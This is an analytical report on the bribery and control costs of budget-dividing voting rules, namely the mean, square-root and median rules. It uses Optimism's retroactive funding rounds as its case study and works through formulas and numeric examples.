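# Bribery and control costs of voting rules that divide a budget

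## Funding votes and the two costs

A group dividing a fixed sum among projects can let every member propose a division and then combine the proposals with a voting rule. An outsider who wants one project to get more can try to change the votes or change who votes. The bribery cost of a rule is the smallest number of votes the outsider must change to increase the project's share by a given amount. The control cost is the smallest number of voters the outsider must add or remove to achieve the same increase. Both measures are relevant even when no crime is involved. For example, when the bribery cost is low, a small change in the ballots can move a lot of money, whether the cause is a payment or a typing error.

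### Optimism's funding rounds

Much of the recent work on these costs concerns Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Its Retroactive Public Goods Funding programme pays people who have already built useful things for the network, in its digital currency, OP. Optimism pays after the work is done because, according to its funding site, people agree more easily on what was useful than on what might be useful later.

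*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the voters, called "badgeholders", as a small group with a reputation in the field. The Optimism Collective selects them and requires them to follow a code of conduct. Each badge is held in a pseudonymous wallet and carries one vote. Most blockchain organisations instead give more votes to those who hold more currency, as *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out. In that paper's model of Optimism's rounds, every badgeholder has the same number of tokens to divide among the projects.

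The group LamprosDAO compiled the sums and the numbers of voters in *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*:

| Round | Paid out | Voters | What a ballot divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million dollars | 24 | tokens among projects |
| 2 | 10 million OP | 74 | tokens among projects |
| 3 | 30 million OP | 146 | tokens among projects |
| 4 | 10 million OP | 133 | weights among measures of activity |
| 5 | 8 million OP | 111 | allocations among projects, within categories |
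| 6 | 2.4 million OP | 178 | allocations among projects, plus a vote on the total |

The voting rule changed almost as often as the budget. Round 1 added up the square roots of votes, Round 2 used the mean, and Rounds 3 and 4 used the median. (LamprosDAO lists a median for Round 2 as well, but Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) gives the mean.) Some admitted voters seem not to have voted. Open Source Observer, a project that publishes data on open-source software, counts 108 ballots in Round 4 and 138 in Round 6. Badgeholders in Round 4 weighted measures such as transaction fees, so an analyst who reuses the data has to compute a "ballot over projects" from those weights. By Round 5, voters were again judging the projects themselves, according to Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*.

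Round 3 showed why bribery is a concern. A project needed votes from at least 17 badgeholders to receive any funding, and 643 applicants were competing for the attention of 145 voters. Applicants wrote to badgeholders en masse. In a small poll that Optimism calls unrepresentative, each badgeholder had received more than 15 direct messages. A handful of badgeholders also abused a feature for sharing proposed votes to promote their own projects. This lobbying fell short of bribery, but Optimism concluded that it needed more research into resistance to collusion and bribes, and later funded some. Yu and colleagues had a grant from the Optimism Foundation. GovXS, the research group to which Briman and colleagues belong, also had one, and its forum thread *Optimism Retro Funding* puts the baseline grant at 9,000 OP.

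Optimism no longer holds such votes. In *Retro Funding 2025* it announced a move to formulas based on usage data, and voters that year chose among the formulas. In January 2026 it paused the programme for at least 12 months (*Season 9*, 2026), with about 775 million of the 850 million OP set aside for it still unspent. In June it indefinitely suspended the Citizens' House, the chamber to which the badgeholders had belonged. Optimism's *Governance Update #12* mentions low and decreasing participation. In November 2026, the latest proposals listed by Agora, the company behind Optimism's voting site, concerned software upgrades, councils and the treasury.

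The unspent reserve of 775 million OP has also shrunk in value. Briman and colleagues put it at 1.3 billion dollars, but at a later price of about nine cents a token it would be worth some 70 million dollars. That price comes from *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve After Late Deciding Vote*, The Defiant's report on an August 2026 vote over a different reserve of 546.9 million OP.

The problem of how to combine voters' preferences has outlasted the programme. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, lists it as still unresolved, and counts more than 150 million dollars distributed by Optimism and two similar schemes, Gitcoin and Octant. Cities face a similar problem in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on part of the municipal budget, although there a project usually gets its full cost or nothing.

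### From hard attacks to large ones

Voting theorists first studied bribery and control as computational problems. In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how hard it is for the person running an election to work out which candidates or voters to add or remove so that a favourite wins. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, first released in 2006, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra asked how hard it is for an outsider to work out whether a certain amount of bribery can make a given candidate win. "Hard" here usually means NP-complete, a term for problems that nobody knows how to solve with a method that stays fast as elections grow. They found that the difficulty varied with the setting. In some settings bribery is NP-complete even though voters can quickly work out how best to misreport their own preferences. In others, bribery is hard when voters have unequal weights but easy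 when each voter has their own threshold for accepting a bribe.

For a long time, the computational hardness of bribery looked like a defence against it. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), a thesis, proves that bribery stays intractable even in two special cases with a frugal briber, and concludes that bribery "may be infeasible in practice".

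That inference is weak for funding votes. Hardness results describe the worst case as elections grow without limit, while a funding vote may have only a hundred ballots. A briber also doesn't need the cheapest possible attack, only one they can afford. Under some rules, the best attack can be found with arithmetic alone.

A second line of work studies the same attacks but asks how large the smallest successful one would be, rather than how hard it is to find. For elections, the long-established measure is the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for someone else to win. Schierreich and Sornat (2026), in *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules*, describe a counterpart for city budgets, the smallest number of rival projects that would have to be deleted from the vote for a losing project to win. The lower the number, the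 closer the project came to winning. They report that earlier work on real city votes found that this number rarely exceeds ten for most projects. They look for faster ways to compute it. Easy computation was previously seen as a weakness because it helps attackers, but it also helps organisers when the size of an attack is used to measure robustness.

Unlike an election, a vote that divides a budget has no single winner to unseat, and a project's share can grow by a little or a lot. Any bribery or control cost therefore has to be stated for a specific target, such as "10 points more of the budget".

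### Ballots, profiles and shares

Suppose that $n$ voters divide a budget among $m$ projects. Each voter has $c$ tokens, and voter $i$ puts $x_{i,p}$ of them on project $p$. No entry is negative, and each voter's entries add up to $c$:

$$
x_{i,p}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_{p=1}^{m} x_{i,p}=c \quad \text{for every voter } i .
$$

The row of numbers $X_i=(x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,m})$ is the voter's ballot, and the $n$ ballots together form the profile $V$. A voting rule $f$ takes the profile and gives each project $p$ a share $f_p(V)$ of the budget. The shares add up to 100%.

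Yu and colleagues use almost the same model. They write the profile as a matrix with a row for each voter and a column for each project, and they give each of the $n$ voters $T/n$ of the $T$ tokens. They let voters leave tokens unspent. Briman and colleagues assume that voters spend everything, reasoning that voters gain by doing so, and the definitions below do the same. Yu and colleagues also forbid anyone to vote from two wallets and fix the number of voters. Control occurs when the number of voters can change.

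The model leaves out what voters want, and both costs are defined without it. Strategyproofness, the property that no voter can gain by misreporting, differs from both because its definition requires specifying what counts as a gain.

Five voters with 100 tokens each will serve as the running example. They have three projects in front of them:

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
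| 2 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Project A has 100 of the 500 tokens, B has 220 and C has 180, so an average gives A 20% of the budget. A median also gives A 20%, because the middle vote for A is 20 and the three middle votes (20, 40 and 40) add up to 100. Since A starts with the same share under both kinds of rule, any difference in the cost of raising that share by 10 percentage points comes from how the rules respond to changed ballots.

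### Bribery cost

To bribe, in this model, is to replace some ballots by others of the same size. The outsider takes the profile $V$ and turns it into a profile $V'$, in which voter $i$ gives $x'_{i,q}$ tokens to project $q$. Among all the altered profiles that reach the target, the bribery cost picks out the one closest to the original. For a project $p$ and a rise of $r$ points,

$$
\text{bribery cost}=\min_{V'}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{q=1}^{m}\left|x_{i,q}-x'_{i,q}\right|
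\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_p(V')\ \ge\ f_p(V)+r .
$$

The double sum is the L1 distance between the two profiles, which is the total absolute change across all entries of all ballots. Half of it is the number of tokens moved, because moving a token from B to A changes two entries by one each.

Briman and colleagues define the cost in words as the minimum expenditure that raises a project's allocation, but their printed formula is only the double sum, without the minimum or the condition that the allocation rises. The sum alone measures the size of one particular alteration to the ballots, whether or not it raises the allocation. For instance, if voters 1 and 5 in the example exchange ballots, 80 tokens move, but the outcome stays the same under any rule that treats voters alike. The cost describes the rule and the profile only when it is the minimum over all alterations that raise the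 project's allocation.

If a rule respects unanimity, no target for A can cost more than 400 tokens, because 400 of the 500 tokens are now on other options, and moving them all to A would give it the whole budget. This limit does not apply to targets above a cap on project funding. LamprosDAO lists a maximum of 5 million OP per project in Round 3, a sixth of that round's budget, and no amount of bribery could have raised a project above it. The set of successful profiles for such a target is empty, so its cost can be called infinite.

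### Units and targets

The size of a bribery cost depends on several choices that papers do not always state. The simplest is whether to count tokens moved or L1 distance. If voter 1's ballot changes from (0, 60, 40) to (10, 50, 40), ten tokens have moved but the L1 distance is 20. This factor of two is the same for every rule, so it never changes a ranking, but it can distort comparisons between two publications or within one. Briman and colleagues' printed formula counts each moved token twice, but in their simulations they assume a cost of one unit per token reallocated.

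Under a rule that pays in proportion to tokens, adding tokens to a project raises its share less than moving the same number from its rivals, because adding also raises the total. If a project has 20 of 100 tokens, moving ten tokens to it from its rivals raises its share to 30%, while adding ten new ones raises it to 30 out of 110, or 27.3%. Reaching 30% would take about 14.3 new tokens. The ratio of added to moved tokens needed to reach a target varies with the target and the rule. A briber could add tokens wherever voters leave some unspent, as the model of Yu and colleagues allows. In this report, a bribe always moves tokens that the voter was already using.

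The target can also be read in two ways. A rise of 10 points takes A from 20% to 30%, whereas a rise of 10% relative to the old share takes it only to 22%. The gap is much larger when there are many projects. Briman and colleagues ran their bribery simulations with 145 projects and targets from 1% to 30%. A project with an average share in such a vote holds about 0.7% of the budget. A 30% relative rise would bring it to 0.9%, and a 30-point rise would bring it to more than 30%, a gain 145 times as large. Briman and colleagues describe the target as an increase of a project's funding by a set percentage, which reads more naturally as a relative rise, though their formal definition uses a rise by some number of tokens.

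A target set as a share of the budget is equivalent to a target set in money only if the budget is fixed. In Round 6, voters also chose the total budget, up to 3.5 million OP, and the median choice was 2.4 million. A larger budget would have given a project more money even if its share stayed the same, so an outsider could also have bribed voters to raise the budget. Defining the target as a share excludes that attack from the bribery cost, which makes rules easier to compare but describes Round 6 slightly less accurately.

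Costs in tokens also grow with the total number of tokens. Briman and colleagues gave 40 simulated voters 200,000 tokens each, or 8 million in total. One percent of all tokens is 80,000 in their simulation but 5 in the example with A, B and C. Comparing votes of different sizes therefore requires dividing the cost by $nc$, the total number of tokens.

### Control cost

Control leaves the existing ballots alone and changes the list of people who cast them. If the outsider removes a set of voters $D$ and adds a set $E$, then

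$$
\text{control cost}=\min_{D,\,E}\ \bigl(|D|+|E|\bigr)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_p\bigl((V\setminus D)\cup E\bigr)\ \ge\ f_p(V)+r ,
$$

where $|D|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of people in the two sets. One can also allow additions only, or removals only, and the three versions can give different answers for the same profile. Removal has a limit that addition lacks: if no voter has put a token on a project, no choice of whom to exclude will help it.

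Who writes the new ballots matters a good deal. In older work on control, the outsider can only choose the added voters from a list of people with known preferences. Briman and colleagues speak of "strategically placed voters", which suggests that the outsider also decides how the added voters vote. This assumption gives the outsider more power, so it is the more cautious one for somebody choosing a rule. Each added voter also brings $c$ new tokens, which makes adding voters more like the case of added tokens above than like bribery. Because the control cost is a whole number of voters, two rules can tie on it even when one is much closer to needing another voter.

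Optimism changed its electorate from round to round. In Round 5 it added 27 guest voters to 84 badgeholders, choosing the guests with an algorithm that scored trust on the code-sharing site GitHub. In Round 6 it added 76 guests, drawn by lot from users of its networks, to 102 badgeholders. Guests made up 24% of the voters in Round 5 and 43% in Round 6. Anyone able to influence the algorithm or the lottery pool could have influenced the control cost without approaching a single voter.

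### One voter's reach and random change

Two further measures turn the question round. Bribery cost and control cost fix the gain and look for the smallest interference that produces it. Voter extractable value fixes the interference at one voter and looks for the largest effect. In the definition of Briman and colleagues, a voter $i$ shifts a set part of their tokens to a single project $k$, and the measure is the greatest resulting change over all voters and projects:

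$$
\text{VEV}=\max_{i,\,k}\ d\bigl(f(V),\,f(V^{(i,k)})\bigr),
$$

where $V^{(i,k)}$ is the profile after the shift and $d$ is a distance between outcomes, for instance L1. In the simulations the voter puts between 90% and 99% of their tokens on the project.

GovXS describes the same quantity to Optimism's voters as the most funding that a malicious actor could extract for a favourite project, and in *Securing Retro Funding Against Malicious Behavior* the attacker puts 100% of their votes on that project. This description measures the project's gain, while the L1 distance measures the total change across all projects. Suppose that voter 1 in the example moves all 100 tokens to A and that the rule takes averages. A rises from 20% to 40%, B falls from 44% to 32%, and C falls from 36% to 28%. A gains 20 points, but the L1 distance between the outcomes is 40, because it also counts the 20 points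 that B and C lose. No voter in the example can change the outcome more than this, so the voter extractable value is 40 in L1 terms. The earlier factor of two therefore appears in the outcome as well.

Expected deviation does without an attacker. Someone alters the ballots at random, by a small amount, and records how far the outcome moves on average:

$$
\text{expected deviation}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[d\bigl(f(V),\,f(V')\bigr)\bigr],
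$$

with $V'$ now a random profile near $V$. Changes in every project's share count, including those that merely pass money from B to C and would not interest a friend of A at all. Briman and colleagues call a rule robust if this average "remains bounded" under small changes. Taken literally, every rule passes, because shares that add up to 100% can never be more than 200 points apart in L1 distance. What distinguishes rules is how large the average is, and that depends on the random changes one feeds in. A tremor in every ballot and a complete rewrite of one ballot can involve the same number of tokens, and there is no reason to expect a given rule to respond to them equally.

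## Bribery under average and square-root rules

### The mean rule

In Round 2 Optimism used the mean rule, which adds up the tokens each project receives and divides the budget in proportion:

$$
f_p(V)=\frac{\sum_{i} x_{i,p}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{q} x_{i,q}}=\frac{1}{nc}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{i,p}.
$$

The denominator is always $nc$, because every voter spends all $c$ tokens. Moving one token to project $p$ therefore raises its share by $1/(nc)$, whichever voter holds the token and whichever rival loses it. No cleverer attack exists, since moving $k$ tokens can never add more than $k$ to the project's total. A rise of $r$ percentage points costs exactly

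$$
\text{bribery cost}=nc\cdot\frac{r}{100}.
$$

When ballots are fractions that add up to 1, the cost is $n$ times the rise in a project's share. The profile affects only how far that share can still rise. In the running example, raising A's share by 10 percentage points costs $5\times100\times0.1=50$ tokens. The briber can take all 50 from voter 1 or ten from each of the five voters, with the same result.

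One ballot thus controls exactly $1/n$ of the budget. According to Optimism's *Announcing the results of RetroPGF 2*, 69 of the 71 selected badgeholders voted in Round 2 (LamprosDAO's count is 74), and all 195 nominees received money. The budget was 10 million OP, so each ballot controlled about 145,000 OP, and the average award was about 51,000 OP. A voter who put everything on one project would have brought it almost three times the average award.

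The formula holds only if the organisers count blank entries as zeros. If they average only the votes above zero, an opponent can lower a project's average by giving it a tiny vote. Yu and colleagues call this the "mean phantom vote attack" and show that adding $k$ tiny votes to $n$ real ones cuts a project's average to $n/(n+k)$ of what it was. In the example, A's average over its four supporters is 25, which gives it 23.8% of the budget after rescaling. If voter 1 then gives A a tiny fraction of a token, the average drops to 20 and the share to 20%. Under this variant, a project's share can also rise when it loses votes. If voter 2 moves their ten tokens from A to B, A's average rises to 30 and its share to 26.8%.

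### The square-root rule

Round 1 used a form of quadratic voting. In the original scheme, which the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl proposed for decisions with a single winner, casting $v$ votes costs $v^2$. Four votes cost 16, so 16 tokens buy four votes and $t$ tokens buy $\sqrt t$. Voters can show that they care a lot about something, but each further vote costs them more than the last. To divide a budget, the rule adds up the square roots and rescales:

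$$
f_p(V)=\frac{R_p}{R},\qquad R_p=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{x_{i,p}},\qquad R=\sum_{q=1}^{m}R_q .
$$

The square root shrinks large entries more than small ones, so it brings the shares closer together. In the example, A's roots add up to 19.4 out of a total of 82.3, which gives A 23.6% of the budget instead of 20%. B falls from 44% to 40.0%, and C barely changes, at 36.4%. Briman and colleagues use a ballot with tokens split 70 to 30 to show that the rule can depart from what a voter asked for. Even if every voter cast that ballot, the budget would be split about 60 to 40.

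To find the effect of a small bribe, suppose that voter $i$ moves $\varepsilon$ tokens from project $q$ to project $p$, having already given something to both. Write $s$ for $p$'s share as a fraction. The slope of $\sqrt x$ is $1/(2\sqrt x)$, so $R_p$ rises by about $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{x_{i,p}})$ and $R_q$ falls by about $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{x_{i,q}})$. The share changes by

$$
\Delta s\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{2R}\left(\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{x_{i,p}}}+\frac{s}{\sqrt{x_{i,q}}}\right).
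$$

The first term comes from the project's gain and the second from its rival's loss. The result depends on whose tokens move and on the other ballots, unlike the mean rule's $\varepsilon/(nc)$.

Take ballots that spread their tokens evenly, with $c/m$ on every project. Then $R=nm\sqrt{c/m}=n\sqrt{mc}$, and the bracket equals $\sqrt{m/c}$. The change is

$$
\Delta s\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{2n\sqrt{mc}}\sqrt{\frac mc}=\frac{\varepsilon}{2nc},
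$$

exactly half the effect under the mean rule, however many projects there are. A small bribe therefore costs twice as much.

Now take a voter who has given the project nothing. The slope of the square root is infinite at zero, so the approximation above fails. The entry's root goes from 0 to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and for small $\varepsilon$

$$
\Delta s\approx\frac{(1-s)\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{R},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
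\varepsilon\approx\left(\frac{R\,\Delta s}{1-s}\right)^{2}.
$$

Halving the target cuts the cost to a quarter. If voters could enter fractions of a token, gaining a tenth of a point for A through voter 1 would cost about 0.012 tokens, compared with half a token under the mean rule.

### The example in numbers

Voter 1 is the only voter with nothing on A, so the cheapest attacks start with that voter. The table shows the most a briber can raise A's share with a given number of whole tokens.

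| Tokens moved to A | Rise under the mean rule | Rise under the square-root rule | Best placement under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 points | 0.94 points | voter 1 |
| 20 | 4 points | 4.6 points | 16 with voter 1, 4 with voter 2 |
| 40 | 8 points | 7.7 points | all with voter 1, taken from C |
| 60 | 12 points | 10.3 points | as for 40, plus 20 with voter 2 |

The first token has almost five times as much effect under the square-root rule as under the average rule. Using all 20 tokens on voter 1 would add 4.5 points, slightly less than dividing them between two voters, because voter 1's entry for A would no longer be close to zero when the later tokens were added. About 29 tokens add 5.8 points under either rule. Smaller increases take fewer tokens under the square-root rule, but larger ones take more, and a rise of 10 points takes 58 tokens instead of 50.

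The best placement for 40 tokens again uses a single voter. Because the square root is steep near zero, taking the last token from a rival's entry removes a whole unit from the rival's sum of roots. Moving all 40 of voter 1's tokens on C gives A 7.7 points, while moving 30 from voter 1 and ten from voter 2 gives only 7.2. A briber who chose the best single token at each step could miss this, so finding the cheapest large attack requires some searching. Under the mean rule, one multiplication is enough.

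Which rule takes more tokens to attack also depends on whether the briber wants A to reach a certain share of the budget or to rise by a certain amount. A starts at 23.6% under the square-root rule and at 20% under the mean rule. Bringing A to 30% takes 34 tokens under the square-root rule and 50 under the mean rule. However, raising A's share by 10 points takes more tokens under the square-root rule.

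A change of profile can matter as much as a change of rule. Suppose that all five voters had cast the ballot (20, 40, 40). A would still have 100 of the 500 tokens, and raising its share by 10 points would still take 50 tokens under the mean rule. Under the square-root rule, the first token would add 0.12 points, about an eighth of its effect in the original profile, and a rise of 10 points would take 80 tokens instead of 58. The square-root rule therefore has no single bribery cost that holds across profiles, as the mean rule does with $nc\cdot r/100$.

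### Sparse ballots

Only one of the 15 entries in the example is blank, but real ballots with hundreds of projects are mostly blank. *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024), which analyses the anonymised votes from Round 3, counts 21,813 votes across 643 projects. That is about 34 votes per project from 145 voters, so badgeholders filled in fewer than a quarter of the entries. Round 3 used a median with a quorum, so these figures show how people fill in a long ballot, not how they would have voted under the square-root rule. Round 1 had a shorter list. Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1* reports 76 nominated projects, of which 58 received money. Unless the organisers applied some minimum, none of the 24 voters gave any tokens to the other 18, because the square-root formula funds any project that receives even one token.

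A simple model shows how much the blanks matter. Let each of $n$ voters divide their tokens equally among $k$ projects and leave the rest blank, so that $R=n\sqrt{kc}$. A briber persuades one voter to move $t$ tokens to a small project that the voter had left blank. The project gains about $\sqrt t/(n\sqrt{kc})$ under the square-root rule and $t/(nc)$ under the mean rule. The ratio of the two gains is

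$$
\frac{\sqrt{t}/(n\sqrt{kc})}{t/(nc)}=\sqrt{\frac{c/k}{t}} .
$$

Here $c/k$ is the size of the voter's usual entry. A bribe brings the new project more money under the square-root rule than under the mean rule as long as the new entry is smaller than the usual one. If the new entry is a hundredth of the usual size, it brings ten times as much. Suppose, for illustration, that Round 1's 24 voters had each backed 25 projects equally. Each ballot would control a 24th of the million dollars, or about 41,700 dollars, and each entry would hold 4% of a ballot. Moving 1% of one ballot to a new project would bring that project about 830 dollars under the square-root rule and 417 under the mean rule.

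Spreading the bribe across voters makes the difference larger. A hundred tokens in one voter's blank entry add 10 to the project's sum of roots, while one token in each of a hundred voters' blank entries adds 100. The attack that uses the fewest tokens may therefore require approaching many people, which the bribery cost does not include. A minimum entry size would weaken this attack. If nobody in the example could give a project fewer than ten tokens, the smallest bribe of voter 1 would add 3.1 points for ten tokens, or about 0.3 points per token instead of 0.94. Yu and colleagues suggest minimum allocations for quadratic voting, among other safeguards.

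### Trading votes

Blank entries also give voters a reason to bribe one another with votes. Yu and colleagues consider two voters with $c$ tokens each. One cares only about project $p$ and the other only about project $q$. If each votes alone, each project gets $\sqrt c$ from its supporter. Suppose instead that the two agree to devote $c$ tokens in total to each project, and that one of them supplies $t$ of the tokens for $p$ and the other supplies $c-t$. The contribution to $p$ is then

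$$
\sqrt t+\sqrt{c-t},
$$

which is largest where its slope is zero:

$$
\frac{1}{2\sqrt t}-\frac{1}{2\sqrt{c-t}}=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\frac c2 .
$$

Each voter gives half their tokens to the other's project. Each project still gets $c$ tokens in total, but its vote total rises by 41%, from $\sqrt c$ to $2\sqrt{c/2}=\sqrt2\,\sqrt c$. The same arithmetic explains why quadratic voting is hard to use on blockchains, where one person can often pose as several by opening more wallets. Optimism's rule of one vote per badgeholder prevents this, but trading with another voter has the same effect as opening a second wallet. If $k$ voters with $k$ different favourites all trade, the factor becomes $\sqrt k$.

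Under the mean rule the trade achieves nothing, since exchanging tokens one for one leaves every total as it was.

The proof assumes that the two voters each care about a single project, have equal budgets and keep their word, and that everyone else's votes are fixed. It also measures success by the sum of roots, while projects receive shares of a budget. If the two voters were the only ones, each project would get half the money with or without the trade. The gain comes at the expense of projects outside the deal, so it approaches 41% only when the two projects receive small shares of the budget. In the Round 1 illustration, suppose two of the 24 voters each back a different project while the other 22 spread their tokens over 25 others. Each of the two projects gets about 8,900 dollars without the trade and 12,500 with it, a gain of 40%. Under the mean rule each would have received 41,700,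 so the trade recovers a small part of what voters who concentrate their tokens lose under the square-root rule.

Voters with milder disagreements can also gain by trading votes. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, study single-winner elections in which voters buy votes at the quadratic price. Suppose one voter casts three votes for one option and one for another, at a cost of $9+1=10$ credits, and a second voter does the reverse. If they swap one vote each way, each casts two votes for each option, at a cost of $4+4=8$. The options' totals are unchanged, and each voter saves two credits. Longer chains of voters can do the same whenever their preferences form a suitable cycle, and Georgescu and colleagues expect almost every real vote to contain one.

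In a budget vote, increasing the sums of roots does not always help both parties. If voters 1 and 5 in the running example each cast the average of their two ballots, the sum of roots rises for all three projects, but A's share grows from 23.6% to 25.9% while B's and C's shares shrink. Voter 1, who had given A nothing, would have no reason to agree.

Round 1's rules were against such deals. OP Labs' *RetroDAO Badge holder instructions* told voters to vote according to their sincere views and not to sell their votes or promise future ones. It also asked them to discuss the round only in public, and to use their own votes to counteract anyone known to be breaking the principles. Voters can counteract a deal only if somebody notices it, and a ballot split between two deserving projects looks ordinary.

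As a remedy, Georgescu and colleagues favour secrecy so strict that voters cannot prove how they voted. *Quadratic voting and collusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong that describes the same two-person trade, explains why this should help. Suppose each voter has 100 dollars. If both keep the bargain and spend 50 dollars on each cause, each cause gets $2\sqrt{50}\approx14.1$ votes. If one voter secretly spends the full 100 on their own cause while the partner keeps the bargain, that cause gets $10+7.1=17.1$ votes and the partner's gets only 7.1. Each voter does better by cheating whatever the other does, so the trade should collapse, leaving each cause with 10 votes. The post argues that it probably would not, because people often keep promises that nobody can check, and two people who can predict each other well enough may cooperate without proof. Even so, according to the post, trades should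 stay small because few people trust many others that much.

Yu and colleagues propose replacing the voters often instead. When the same people vote in every round, each has a reason to honour a trade because they may want to trade again. Rotation weakens that reason, so trades are harder to sustain. Yu and colleagues still tentatively recommend quadratic voting, partly because of their simulations. They concede that judging technical projects takes expertise and that the pool of informed voters to rotate through may be small. Rotation also works only if traders fear betrayal, and if ballots are public, even two strangers who will never vote together again can check each other's votes before the round closes.

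## Bribery under median rules

Under the mean rule, a single very large vote can greatly increase a project's allocation. A participant in Optimism's discussion of Round 3 gave an example of 17 votes between 10 OP and 4 million OP, where one outlier raised the mean to 247,600 OP while the median was 5,000 OP. According to GovXS's *Making Optimism Retro Funding Strategyproof* (2024), Optimism switched to a median in Round 3 to reduce the impact of such votes. However, a briber can choose whose ballot to change, and under a median the best choice is often a ballot near the middle.

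### The plain median

The plain median pays each project the middle one of its votes. Let the number of voters $n$ be odd, write $h=(n+1)/2$, and put project $p$'s votes in order from the smallest, $x_{(1)}$, to the largest, $x_{(n)}$. The median is $M=x_{(h)}$. To raise it by $d$ tokens, a briber needs at least $h$ votes of $M+d$ or more. The cheapest votes to use are the $h$ highest ones. Each of them is already at $M$ or above, so none needs more than $d$ extra tokens:

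$$
\text{bribery cost}=\sum_{j=h}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\;M+d-x_{(j)}\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{n+1}{2}\,d .
$$

The middle vote itself always needs the full $d$, so the cost is never below $d$. Under the mean rule, the same rise costs $nd$. The plain median therefore costs at most 60% as much as the mean rule with five voters, and at most 50.3% as much with 145, whatever the profile. (If $n$ is even and the rule averages the two middle votes, the upper limit is $(n/2+1)d$.)

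In the running example, A's votes are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A briber who wants a median of 30 only has to change voter 3's vote, because voters 4 and 5 already give A at least 30. If voter 3 moves 10 tokens from C to A and votes (30, 40, 30), the three medians become 30, 40 and 30. A gains 10 points from moving 10 tokens, while the same gain takes 50 tokens under the mean rule and 58 under the square-root rule.

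If all five voters had cast the ballot (20, 40, 40), no voter would have been above the median. The briber would have had to raise three voters by ten tokens each, for a total of 30, which is the upper limit. This is still less than the 50 tokens needed under the mean rule and the 80 under the square-root rule.

These low costs are compatible with the median's reputation for robustness, because raising a vote far above the middle doesn't affect the median, while raising the middle vote can change the median more than the mean. Suppose that voter 5, who already gives A more than anyone else, moves all 60 remaining tokens to A. The mean rule gives A another 12 points, but A's median stays at 20. Moving voter 3's ten tokens to A adds 2 points under the mean rule and 10 under the median.

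More generally, $k$ voters can push the median up by at most $k$ places in the order, from $x_{(h)}$ to $x_{(h+k)}$, however extreme their votes. How much money this moves depends on the gaps between neighbouring votes. Yu and colleagues give an extreme case with four votes of 0 and four of 100, where the mean and the median are both 50. Adding one more vote of 0 lowers the mean to 44.4 and the median to 0.

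The median rule resists bribery better than the mean rule if one counts people instead of tokens. Suppose that 145 voters all give a project nothing and a briber wants it to get 1% of the budget. Under the mean rule, that takes 1.45 ballots' worth of tokens, which two voters can supply. Under the median rule, 73 voters must each give the project 1% of their tokens, or 0.73 ballots' worth in total. The briber therefore needs about half as many tokens under the median rule but has to persuade about 36 times as many people.

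### Rescaling

Medians seldom add up to the whole budget. When GovXS applied the plain median to the votes from Round 4, it paid out 9.15 million of the 10 million OP. The rescaled median rule corrects this by dividing each median by their sum:

$$
f_p(V)=\frac{M_p}{\sum_{q}M_q}.
$$

A project's share now depends on its rivals' medians as well as its own, so a briber can raise the share by lowering a rival's median. If voter 1 moves ten tokens from C to B, C's median falls from 40 to 30 and the medians add up to 90. A's share rises from 20% to 22.2%, even though A receives no tokens. Under the mean rule, giving the same ten tokens to A would have added 2 percentage points.

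It also matters which rival loses the tokens. When voter 3 gives A ten tokens taken from C, C's median falls and A gets 30%. If the ten tokens come from B, neither rival's median changes, because B still has three votes of 40 or more. The medians are then 30, 40 and 40, and A gets only 27.3%. If the rivals' medians add up to $R$ and stay there, a share of $s$ requires the project's own median to reach

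$$
M_p'=R\,\frac{s}{1-s}.
$$

For A to reach 30% against $R=80$, its median must be 34.3. The briber then has to raise voter 4's vote as well as voter 3's, which costs 18.6 tokens instead of 10.

The limit of $(n+1)d/2$ no longer holds exactly after rescaling. For example, if three voters submit the ballots (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), each project's median is 50. The medians add up to 150, so rescaling gives each project a third of the budget. Raising project A's share by one point costs 2 tokens under the plain median, 2.2 under the rescaled median and 3 under the mean rule.

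### Round 3's quorum

Because most entries on Round 3's ballots were blank, a median that counted blanks as zeros would have paid most projects nothing. According to Optimism's *How to Vote*, the organisers therefore took the median of the votes that badgeholders had actually cast on a project. A blank entry meant indifference and did not count, while an explicit vote of 0 did. Besides the quorum of 17 votes, a project needed a result of more than 1,500 OP to receive money. Optimism then scaled the results to the round's 30 million OP. (The formula that Briman and colleagues give for this rule leaves out the zeros along with the blanks.)

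When blanks are left out, far fewer voters decide a project's median. The formula for the plain median then uses $v$, the number of votes on the project, instead of $n$. Nine equal votes fix the median of 17. For a project that nobody had voted for, a briber could have arranged nine votes of 5 million OP, the most a voter could give one project, and eight votes of 0. The project's median would have been 5 million OP before scaling. The nine large votes would have used 45 million tokens, about 1% of what the 145 badgeholders could spend. Under the mean rule, 1% of the tokens would have brought the project about 310,000 OP.

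The quorum also means that a single vote can make a project's funding jump. A project with 16 votes of 100,000 OP is one short of the quorum and gets nothing. One more vote of any size meets the quorum, and the median stays at 100,000 OP even if that vote is 0. The cheapest bribe only changes a blank entry to a zero, so its cost is zero under a measure based on tokens moved.

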